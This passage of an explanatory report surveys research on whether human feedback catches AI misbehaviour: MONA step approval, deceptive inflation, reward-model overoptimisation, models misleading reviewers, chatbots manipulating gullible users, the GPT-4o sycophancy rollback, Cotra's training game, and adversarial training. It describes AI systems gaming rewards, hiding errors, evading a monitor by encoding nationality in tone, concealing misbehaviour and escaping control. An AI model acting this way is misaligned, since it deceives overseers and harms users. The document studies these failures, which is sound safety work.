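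*RELACE* (2026) tries to divide the credit more precisely. After the agent finishes, the method compares the probability the system assigns to a particular action with and without the observed outcome added to the information the agent had at the time. The change is an estimate of the action's share in the outcome. This requires only existing records, not new attempts, but it relies on the system's own estimate of which actions go with which outcomes. Cardiologists misjudged this kind of link in 1988. The heart trial settled the question more reliably by randomly giving otherwise similar patients different treatments. Developers can do the same in a simulated environment, but seldom with advice already in use.

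### Approving each step in advance

Another way to deal with late harm is to have an overseer judge each step by its foreseeable merits instead of scoring final outcomes. In a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Some researchers want to prevent a kind of reward hacking in which several steps together produce a high score that none would earn alone. For example, an agent whose task is to cheer patients up might order a nerve toxin, book a clinic, and then send in photographs of smiling faces. If reviewers score only the photographs, training strengthens all three steps.

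Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximise

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

so an early step earns credit for whatever it makes possible later. The new method replaces the second term with an approval score from an overseer:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows from it. An overseer who saw the order for nerve toxin would ask how it could make anyone happier. If the answer were unconvincing, the order would get a low score, and the happy photographs at the end would not raise it. The agent can still carry out long plans, because it learns to take steps that the overseer expects to help complete the task.

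The simplest of the three experiments uses a small grid on which an agent must push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If the intended solution takes 5 moves, it earns 0.95. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can put both boxes into the hole. If this takes 15 moves, it earns 1.85. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera. When each move earned only its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped.

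The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass, so its reward was high but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. Training with approval of single steps led to lower reward but better code. The setting is somewhat artificial because Farquhar and colleagues had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had room to improve it.

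In the last experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When only the applicant's nationality was changed, from Welsh to English, the summary described the finances more doubtfully. The model trained with single-step approval did not do this, and its decisions stayed the same when the nationality changed.

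### Should the overseer see the outcome?

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see the consequences before they give a verdict, but Farquhar and colleagues want approval to be independent of those consequences. Farquhar's group tested the difference in the loan experiment by having a frozen copy of the decision-maker act on each summary and using its result as the approval score. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, now as a signal to the frozen copy.

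The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because each method deals with a different failure. The shopping chatbot's lie was a single step that earned approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent such lies, because an agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current step. They would leave these lies to scalable oversight, the help for reviewers described in the previous section.

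| Method | Basis of the mark | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindsight simulation | A simulated consequence | Advice that wins approval by raising false hopes | Harm the simulator cannot predict, or an agent that learns to steer the simulation |
| Approval of steps | An overseer's forecast for each step | Plans whose harmless-looking parts add up to cheating | A single step that only looks useful, or harm the overseer cannot foresee |

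The heart drugs would have passed under either method. In 1988, a doctor would have said that prescribing flecainide was a sensible step, and many doctors thought the answer was obvious. Approving steps makes training less likely to teach a system to seek out harms that raise its score, but it cannot correct a mistake that the overseer shares.

Training a program only on approved steps also has drawbacks. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so a program trained this way would probably never have learned it. Developers would also have to choose steps small enough that people could judge them and no single step could do unacceptable harm.

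Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems. In January 2025, they thought developers could probably detect and repair reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. That judgement looks less secure given that OpenAI's models exploited an internal system unnoticed for two months.

The remaining practical difficulty is where the approval should come from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the game with the boxes and the camera. In the original team's released data, an ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. But that overseer's approval scores came from a solution already known to be right, and nobody has such a solution for a new drug.

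Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one made of two models. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, the other predicted how likely it was to lead to the cheat, and the approval score was the difference between them. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this poor result mainly to the short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has learned very little will rarely cheat, so it is still unclear whether a trained overseer would prevent cheating in an agent competent enough to try it.

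## Does training on reviewers' verdicts produce results that only look good?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested RLHF on simulated robots. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, taught one robot to do a backflip. Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to win the comparisons more easily by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

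Anyone looking from the side would have seen at once that the hand was empty. But reviewers didn't judge the side view, so an empty hand in the right place could earn as good a mark as one holding the object. This report has so far treated reviewers' mistakes as a fixed share of their verdicts, but that share can grow once a system learns from those verdicts.

### How training multiplies a mistake

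Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot fails 1,000 times. In 980 cases it plainly misses the object, and the reviewer carelessly accepts 1% of these. In the other 20 the hand happens to hide the object, and the reviewer accepts 90%. The reviewer's false positive rate is then

(980 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.9) / 1,000 ≈ 2.8%

which sounds excellent. Now let training repeat the accepted attempts and drop the rejected ones, a crude version of the adjustment formula. The accepted failures consist of about 10 plain misses and 18 hidden objects, so the trick has grown from 2% of failures to 65%. If the robot goes on failing in those proportions, the same reviewer, exactly as careful as before, accepts 59% of the failures. After another round the figure is 89%.

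Training also makes real grasps more frequent, because the reviewer accepts them too, and if they are common at the start they may outnumber the tricks. A robot that can barely grasp starts with few real grasps to reinforce. The trick is therefore most likely to prevail when real success is hard and the appearance of success is easy. A developer who measures the false positive rate before training will get 2.8% and expect a much stronger training signal than the reviewer will provide.

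Tigers' coloring evolved through a similar process. People easily see an orange animal in a green forest, but tigers' prey confuse orange with green. Tigers' hunting success depended on what their prey could see, so their fur could become bright orange without making hunting much harder. Tigers didn't intend to deceive their prey, and a system that learns from verdicts can likewise develop tricks without intending to deceive its reviewers.

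The comparison has limits because developers, unlike deer, can bring in a reviewer who sees colour or add white lines to the scene, provided they know which view is missing. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules that fit their training data, so they are less likely than animals to pick up oddities that nobody selected for. That is reassuring when the honest behaviour is the simpler one, but for a clumsy robot, blocking a camera is probably simpler than grasping.

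### What the reviewer believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. Let s be everything that happened in one attempt and G(s) its true value. The reviewer sees only o, perhaps a log file, and has to guess the rest. B(s | o) is the probability that the reviewer gives to s after seeing o. The attempt then appears to be worth

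apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened. The reviewer chooses between two attempts by the usual RLHF formula, with apparent values in place of r. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the reviewer saw everything. The reward model therefore learns the apparent value, and the system learns to maximise it.

An invented example shows the effect. An agent installs software, and half of its installations fail whatever it does. A visible success is worth 1 and a visible failure −1. The agent can also suppress the error message, which leaves the log silent. The reviewer believes that a silent log means success with probability 0.7, so it appears to be worth

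0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

If the agent shows its errors, its average mark is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If it hides them, its average mark is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The true average is 0 either way, because hiding an error doesn't fix it, but training will favour the agent that hides its errors.

The agent has an incentive to hide errors even when the reviewer is less trusting than this. If the reviewer gives a silent log only a 10% chance of being a success, hiding errors still earns an average of 0.1, compared with 0 for showing them. The incentive disappears when the reviewer knows that a silent log means failure, because a silent log then scores −1 and hiding errors also averages 0.

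Lang and colleagues point out that a reviewer who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would give it marks that are right on average. But a system in training keeps changing, so the reviewer's knowledge of it goes out of date. For example, a silent log may have meant success 70% of the time before the agent began hiding errors, but less often afterwards.

In the example Lang and colleagues use, the agent has to install two pieces of graphics software. If the log shows nothing about the second one, the agent either skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. The less the reviewer suspects hiding, the more reward the agent gets for it. In small simulations, the agent switched from honest installation to hiding at exactly the level of suspicion the mathematics predicted.

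### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Let J be the average true value of what a system does, and J_obs the average apparent value. Let E+ be the average amount by which the reviewer overrates its results, and E− the average amount by which the reviewer underrates them. Then

J_obs = J + E+ − E−

Hiding errors in the example above gives J = 0, E+ = 0.7 and E− = 0. Lang and colleagues define two faults, each relative to some other way of behaving:

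- Deceptive inflation raises both J_obs and E+. The system looks better, and the reviewer overrates it more.
- Overjustification lowers both J and E−. The reviewer underrates the system less, but it has paid for this with worse work.

Lang and colleagues compare the second, less obvious fault to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor proving how hard last week's work was, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Their software example is an installation that prints nothing when it succeeds. If the reviewer is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print long reports that the reviewer would rather not read.

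Their main theorem is that a system that looks best to the reviewer but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best system that doesn't look best. This follows from the equation. The first system has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E+ − E− must be larger. That requires a larger E+, a smaller E− or both. A larger E+ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a smaller E− together with the lower J is overjustification.

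The proof assumes that the reviewer always sees the same thing when the same events occur, has one fixed set of values, and chooses by the standard formula, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic about human judgement. It also assumes that developers collect unlimited comparisons. The theorem applies only when the behaviour that looks best to the reviewer differs from the best behaviour, and it doesn't quantify the difference. The two are the same if the reviewer can see everything that matters.

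To correct for the reviewer's limited view, Lang and colleagues tried telling the training program what the reviewer believes on seeing each log. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because the reviewer's choices show only the average value of events that look identical. No amount of feedback can then show which event the reviewer would prefer. In real use, developers would also have to work out what each reviewer believes.

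### Where the true score starts to fall

The theorem describes a system that training has pushed to the best-looking behaviour. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured what happens before training reaches that point. They could not ask people to judge enough results, so they used a large reward model in place of people to provide the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller models.

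The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Let d measure how far the system's answers have moved from where they started. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) When the system simply produced many answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the true score followed

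true score = d × (α − β × d)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants for a given small reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first curve peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. Larger reward models with more comparisons to learn from held off the decline, which gives some support to the idea that better feedback buys room for more training.

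In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that training several reward models and giving more weight to the lower scores greatly reduced the decline. But in 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. All of these experiments used systems that are small by today's standards, and they relied on having a true score. A developer whose best measure is the judgment of the same reviewers the system is learning to please can't see when the true score peaks and stop training there.

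### Wrong answers that convince people

Gao and colleagues used a program in place of human judges, while Wen and colleagues paid people for 150 hours of judging. In one of Wen's tasks, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models in turn. A specialised one had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and a general one had learned from the choices of ordinary chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and did not know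 whether a result came from the model before or after RLHF.

Training raised the reviewers' approval by 6.0 percentage points with the specialised reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for programs, but the share of correct results barely changed.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong results accepted, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
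| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the AI was trained with the specialised reward model, reviewers choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the answers both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the reviewers, depending on the task, made more mistakes than before, so a few gullible people do not explain the result.

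Training changed the wrong answers. Before training, the question-answering model invented evidence, but often badly. Afterwards it made up figures that reviewers found authoritative, and its arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests, although the model had never seen them. The code was also more tangled, so reviewers gave up on following the logic and relied on tests that the code could pass.

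Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at recognising faults that researchers had deliberately trained into another model, but on these wrong programs it did little better than guessing. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness rather than reviewers' verdicts, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

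### The stories that stopped too soon

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll repeated this study to build on it and noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. They traced this to the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

The code cut off each story after about 480 tokens, though the stories averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and his colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from what was left. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward a right answer only by how the argument sounded.

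They fixed the question-answering setting that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model with room for the whole story, gave the story to the reward model too, and let the system reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. To see how much the newer model contributed, they withheld the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the original decline depended partly on other details of the older setup.

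Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not rerun the human study, the specialised reward model or the programming task. They did find that the original code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that reviewers struggled to read. Wen's group defended the missing information as realistic, because a hurried reviewer can't read a long document either. The critics answer that the original paper never mentions it. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the paper greatly overstates how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

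The verdicts in the table are still real, and people did accept more of the wrong answers, but the repaired run changes the likely explanation. In the original run, the system could not find the truth and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could only improve persuasion. Those conditions are more like a hard problem in biology than a question about a story that everyone can read. In the repaired run, the system could find the truth, and doing so earned more reward than persuasion. Nobody knows whether the 28% of its answers that were still wrong had become more convincing, because only human reviewers could have shown that.

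Most systems that people use fall somewhere between the two versions of the experiment. They can do many tasks honestly, but they can also write fluently about some tasks they can't do at all. Training on both kinds of task may improve honest work on the first and bluffing on the second, and the average score across all tasks would show only progress.

### Users who approve of the wrong thing

The reviewers in that study were outsiders paid to be accurate. Chatbot users rate answers to their own messages, and they may like an answer that anyone else would find appalling. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at the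 start it behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds it had learned to do harm in all four kinds of conversation tested.

| Conversation | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a plan the user already favours | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip, with a broken booking tool | No mention of the error, which the user cannot see | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to put the user off travelling |
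| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A user who tries it and enjoys it for now | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The booking case closely matches the model in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, in which an error is hidden and the reviewer believes the reply. In the first case, though, the user sees the whole reply and likes it. A chatbot that urges a recovering addict to have another hit is as conspicuous a failure as a paralysed face, but the addict may rate the reply highly, and only the addict's rating counts. The objection assumes that whoever sees the result will recognise it as bad, which is safer to assume of a hired reviewer than of someone with a craving.

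Williams and colleagues accept that most users in real therapy-like conversations would not reward a chatbot for encouraging harm, so they made only 2% of the simulated users easy to win over and had the rest reward good advice. The chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups by what users said about themselves, and it encouraged harm only in the 2%. In one pair of nearly identical cases, it gave sensible advice to a user whose description suggested independence and harmful advice to one whose description suggested gullibility. It also learned to pick out its targets when their descriptions did not explicitly call them gullible.

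Common safety tests mostly missed the change. On standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before, and when only 2% of users were easy to win over, the difference disappeared. This is again a sampling problem, because benchmark questions come from other sources and may never include the kind of user who sets off the behaviour. A random sample of a few hundred of the chatbot's own conversations would almost certainly include some of the vulnerable users, and an outsider reading the replies would usually see what was wrong. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend checking outputs from the conversations used in training, which only the developer can do.

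The researchers tried two remedies during training. The first was to mix in examples from standard safety datasets. Even when these made up three quarters of the training data, the chatbot still encouraged harm in the therapy conversations. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer watching them would have thought the remedy was working.

The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and started discouraging people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter did not catch this. The same can happen with any automatic monitor whose alarms feed into training.

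The users were simulated, and the researchers say these users behaved unrealistically in the advice task. Carroll, who helped lead this study, is also one of the three critics of the study of misled reviewers. His two papers are compatible because a system can usually learn more about a user than about a paid reviewer. It usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will mark its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on reviewers in general, whereas a user's own messages show what that user wants to hear.

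### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025 something similar happened in a real product, with milder effects on far more people. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it also supported delusions.

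OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. User ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before release. The automatic tests generally gave good results, and a small number of users seemed to like the new model in an experiment. The safety tests concentrated on other dangers, such as malicious users, and no test that could block the release measured flattery. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results from the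 automatic tests and the user experiment, and released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about another day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that statement, as quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The hindsight method in the previous section tries to correct this weakness.

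This episode is the best real test of the objection so far, and much of it supports the objection. People noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI corrected it. Some expert testers had sensed it even earlier, though the automatic measures had not detected it. If OpenAI had given more weight to people who looked closely and less to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it might never have released the update. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

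But users' approval was also part of the training, and the users in the trial liked the result, so both sets of verdicts wrongly favored the praise. A little praise in one conversation is pleasant, and as with the goblins, the pattern shows only when people compare many answers, which they did after the release.

### Learning to pass

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that this sort of failure would get worse as systems became more capable, and that ordinary corrections would hide the worsening. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train one powerful model on a wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. The company takes the obvious precautions of hiring thoughtful reviewers, setting up tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and marking down any bad behaviour it finds.

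She expects these precautions to work on everything that the company can recognise and test for, such as prejudiced remarks, encouragement of self-harm or the accidental deletion of a customer's files. Paralysed faces would belong on the same list. She worries about what else the feedback teaches. A model able to do research would understand that it is in training, and would also know who marks its work and what those people get wrong. Wherever reviewers hold a false belief, the model scores higher by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Her example is an AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would have scored higher by playing down any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

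The highest-scoring behaviour is therefore to be honest except where deception scores higher. Cotra calls this playing the training game. When the company catches a deception and marks it down, it changes which deceptions score well, but not the general policy.

The argument depends on how well the model knows its reviewers. Suppose it faces 1,000 tasks, scoring 1 when it tells the truth and 0 when it lies, except in 10 tasks where the reviewers are wrong and the scores are reversed. A model that never lies scores 990, and one that lies only in those 10 tasks scores 1,000. But a model that lies in 50 tasks chosen at random scores about 941, so honesty scores higher unless the model can tell the two kinds of task apart. Even a model that lies only in the right 10 tasks gains just 1% or so over an honest one. If "tell the truth" is the simpler rule, a tendency of training to find simple rules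 might outweigh that gain. Some researchers have raised this point with Cotra, who answers that it is risky to count on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model and yet too weak to find the policy that scores best.

The evidence supports parts of Cotra's argument. The experiments on ten known failures showed that training reduces familiar misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that even a small model can learn which users to mislead, and that added safety training can improve test scores while the harm continues. This is close to what Cotra predicts, and it appeared in a model with far less understanding than she assumes. The harmful habits also spread from the conversations where the model learned them to others of the same kind, and often to different kinds.

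Evidence that models deliberately try to maximise marks is much weaker. Williams and colleagues let one of their harmful models write out private reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harm as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, and only rarely stated a harmful motive. That looks more like rationalising a habit than planning to fool a reviewer. But written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so this isn't strong evidence against a plan either.

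GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal its misbehaviour are closer to what Cotra had in mind, but a model that played the game well would not have been caught so easily. Cotra thinks playing the game does limited damage as long as people control the model closely, much as flattery and salesmanship do among humans. She expects the catastrophe after the model's release, when millions of copies are doing work that nobody can follow and a bad mark may no longer be enough to stop them.

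## What if the first bad outcome cannot be undone?

Reviewers rate an act only after the system has tried it, so a low rating cannot prevent that first attempt. It can only make the system less likely to repeat the act after another round of training. Developers can therefore learn from a bad outcome only if they see it and still control the system afterwards.

Most terrible outcomes leave that control intact. If a system kills a simulated patient, nobody is harmed and training continues. If it kills a real one, no correction will bring her back, but the developer can withdraw the system and train it differently, and later patients will be safer. The objection therefore still holds after such a death. It fails when an outcome removes the reviewers or puts the system out of their reach. In Scott Alexander's example, an AI ends cancer by starting a nuclear war, which would leave no reviewers.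 An AI that had copied itself onto computers its developers did not control would not return for more training.

### Acts too rare to turn up

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a system makes a million attempts in training, and reviewers check every one and spot 99% of the harmful acts. People then use the system a billion times.

| | Act that arises once in 10,000 attempts | Act that arises once in 100 million attempts |
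| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected occurrences in training | 100 | 0.01 |
| Expected low marks | 99 | about 0.01 |
| Expected occurrences in use, if training changes nothing | 100,000 | 10 |

Reviewers will give the common act plenty of low marks, so training will probably make it much rarer. The rare act has a 99% chance of never occurring in training. If it never occurs there, even perfect reviewers would have nothing to mark, and it is then almost certain to happen in use.

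A record without failures also doesn't rule out rare ones. If a failure occurs with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After a million attempts without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in a million, which could still mean nearly 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To rule out a rate of one in 100 million with the same confidence, they would need 300 million attempts without a failure, or about 12,000 training steps of the size that Xiaomi's team used.

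The gap between these invented numbers is close to the real one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but could not do the same for hundreds of millions of outputs in deployment.

Whether ten failures in a billion uses matter depends on what each one does. If people use the system 10 million times a day, the failures come about ten days apart. A developer who notices the first and repairs the system within a week will probably prevent most of the other nine, but the first may do harm that nobody can undo.

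### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets something unfamiliar, but the damage stays small and retraining corrects the behaviour.

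Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The system meets the low-stakes goal if, compared with a well-behaved system, its total loss grows no faster than

ρ × k × √T

up to a constant factor. Take the constant as 1, with ρ = 1 and k = 100. After a million decisions the loss is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is at most a million, or 0.01 per decision. Early mistakes matter less and less, because √T grows more slowly than T.

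But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total at stake, and the limit would rule out nothing. Christiano also has to assume that no AI can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. He accepts that nobody can prove such a limit for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold.

On this definition, developers can rely on ordinary feedback to correct a chatbot's bad jokes, and perhaps even its flattery, since OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps, and points out that it could still deteriorate if people understood none of those steps. The objection doesn't cover that danger, which is real but inconspicuous.

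Ziegler and colleagues describe a high-stakes setting in which a system must do an ordinary task well and must never fail in a particular catastrophic way. They assume that reviewers can recognise every catastrophe they see, which is also the objection's premise about conspicuous outcomes. The remaining difficulty is finding the catastrophes in time.

### Hunting for failures

If an act is too rare to wait for, developers can look for it. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which a system does worst, and developers then train the system on them. Ziegler and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research tried this on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and any new injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence on how likely it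 was to describe an injury, and the system discarded every sentence that scored above a very low threshold. The researchers chose injuries partly because people without special training can recognise them.

The classifier learned from about 166,000 examples that people had labelled. Contractors then wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier labelled harmless. They worked unaided at first, and later used a tool that highlighted the words influencing the classifier and suggested replacements. GPT-3, an early language model, paraphrased some of these passages to produce more. After each kind of attack, the researchers retrained the classifier on the passages it had misclassified.

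The final classifier was harder to fool than the original. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. But on about 100,000 ordinary examples, the two classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Most of the reliability came from the strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

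Of the roughly 74,000 sentences that the final classifier let through, two were misses, or about one in 37,000. If that rate held, 100 million stories would contain some 2,700 injuries. Because the estimate is based on only two misses, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published a few months later, was much more critical. Redwood had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury, and had fallen well short. It regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. One researcher had since spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once. Any reader would have recognized the injury immediately, but the classifier put its probability at 0.10%.

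A classifier trained on thousands of attacks still missed some violent passages. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the project, notes that several of these passages open with gentle romance, contain a few words of extreme violence and then switch abruptly to text from an unrelated genre. The post suggests that the classifier had so many other ways to categorise the passage that the injury hardly counted.

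The contractors' instructions were also at fault. Redwood had asked for passages that scored as low as possible while still containing an injury, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had slit another person's throat the day before. The classifier saw few examples of unambiguous, severe violence disguised by odd prose. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks without becoming more reliable on other passages.

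This is direct evidence against the objection's fifth premise, that marking down some versions of an outcome discourages the rest. But it is old and comes from a small model, and Redwood did not consider it a proper negative result, because better choices in training might have changed it. Some failures came from misunderstanding. According to the blog post, one passage had a crate that would crush a character's legs when a timer ran out, and the classifier did not grasp that "the timer ran out" meant an injury. A more capable model would make fewer such mistakes.

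Redwood sees one reason for optimism, because the catastrophes that worry it most require great skill, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding the operators false readings. A system cannot do such a thing by accident, in the way that the classifier let injuries through, so a capable system with the right incentives should find it easy to refrain. Paralysing every face on Earth would also require great skill.

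### Options that arrive with ability

Adversarial training can find only acts that the system is already able to perform, so extra attempts or reviewers will not reveal an act that is not yet possible. As a system becomes more capable, it gains options, and its best solution may change from an ordinary one to an extreme one even though its aim stays the same. Yudkowsky calls this the context change problem.

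Suppose an AI learns to make people smile by telling jokes, and later by pestering them until they smile to get rid of it. Reviewers rate the pestering poorly, it stops, and the developers conclude that they know how to handle an AI that goes too far. But training may have removed only the pestering and left the AI aiming to get smiles by whatever method works best. That aim becomes dangerous when the AI learns enough pharmacology to drug people into smiling. Yudkowsky expects early failures to mislead developers in this way because they look mild and easy to fix.

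In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he adds that training a useful system must involve leaps of this kind. Developers cannot run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so a system able to build it must have carried its abilities over from cheaper and safer tasks. Its good behaviour would have to carry over just as far.

Yudkowsky also tried to estimate how many problems appear late. His example of a late problem was an AI that makes itself look better behaved to deceive its programmers. He argued that if this is about the median problem in order of appearance, half of the problems will show up only after it does. He admits this is a guess. Models far weaker than he had in mind have since shown crude versions of this deception. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have evidence of misbehaviour concealed. At least one supposedly late problem has therefore appeared while developers can study it,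 but it is unknown how many others will.

He does discuss deliberately creating, in a laboratory, problems that would otherwise appear late. For this to work, researchers would have to foresee all the problems that matter, produce them in a weaker system, and find solutions that still hold in a stronger one. The work on ten known failures easily met the second requirement, since the models already misbehaved, and made progress on the third by transferring its remedies to larger models. It had no way to address whether researchers can foresee all the problems that matter.

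### Good behaviour in a sandbox

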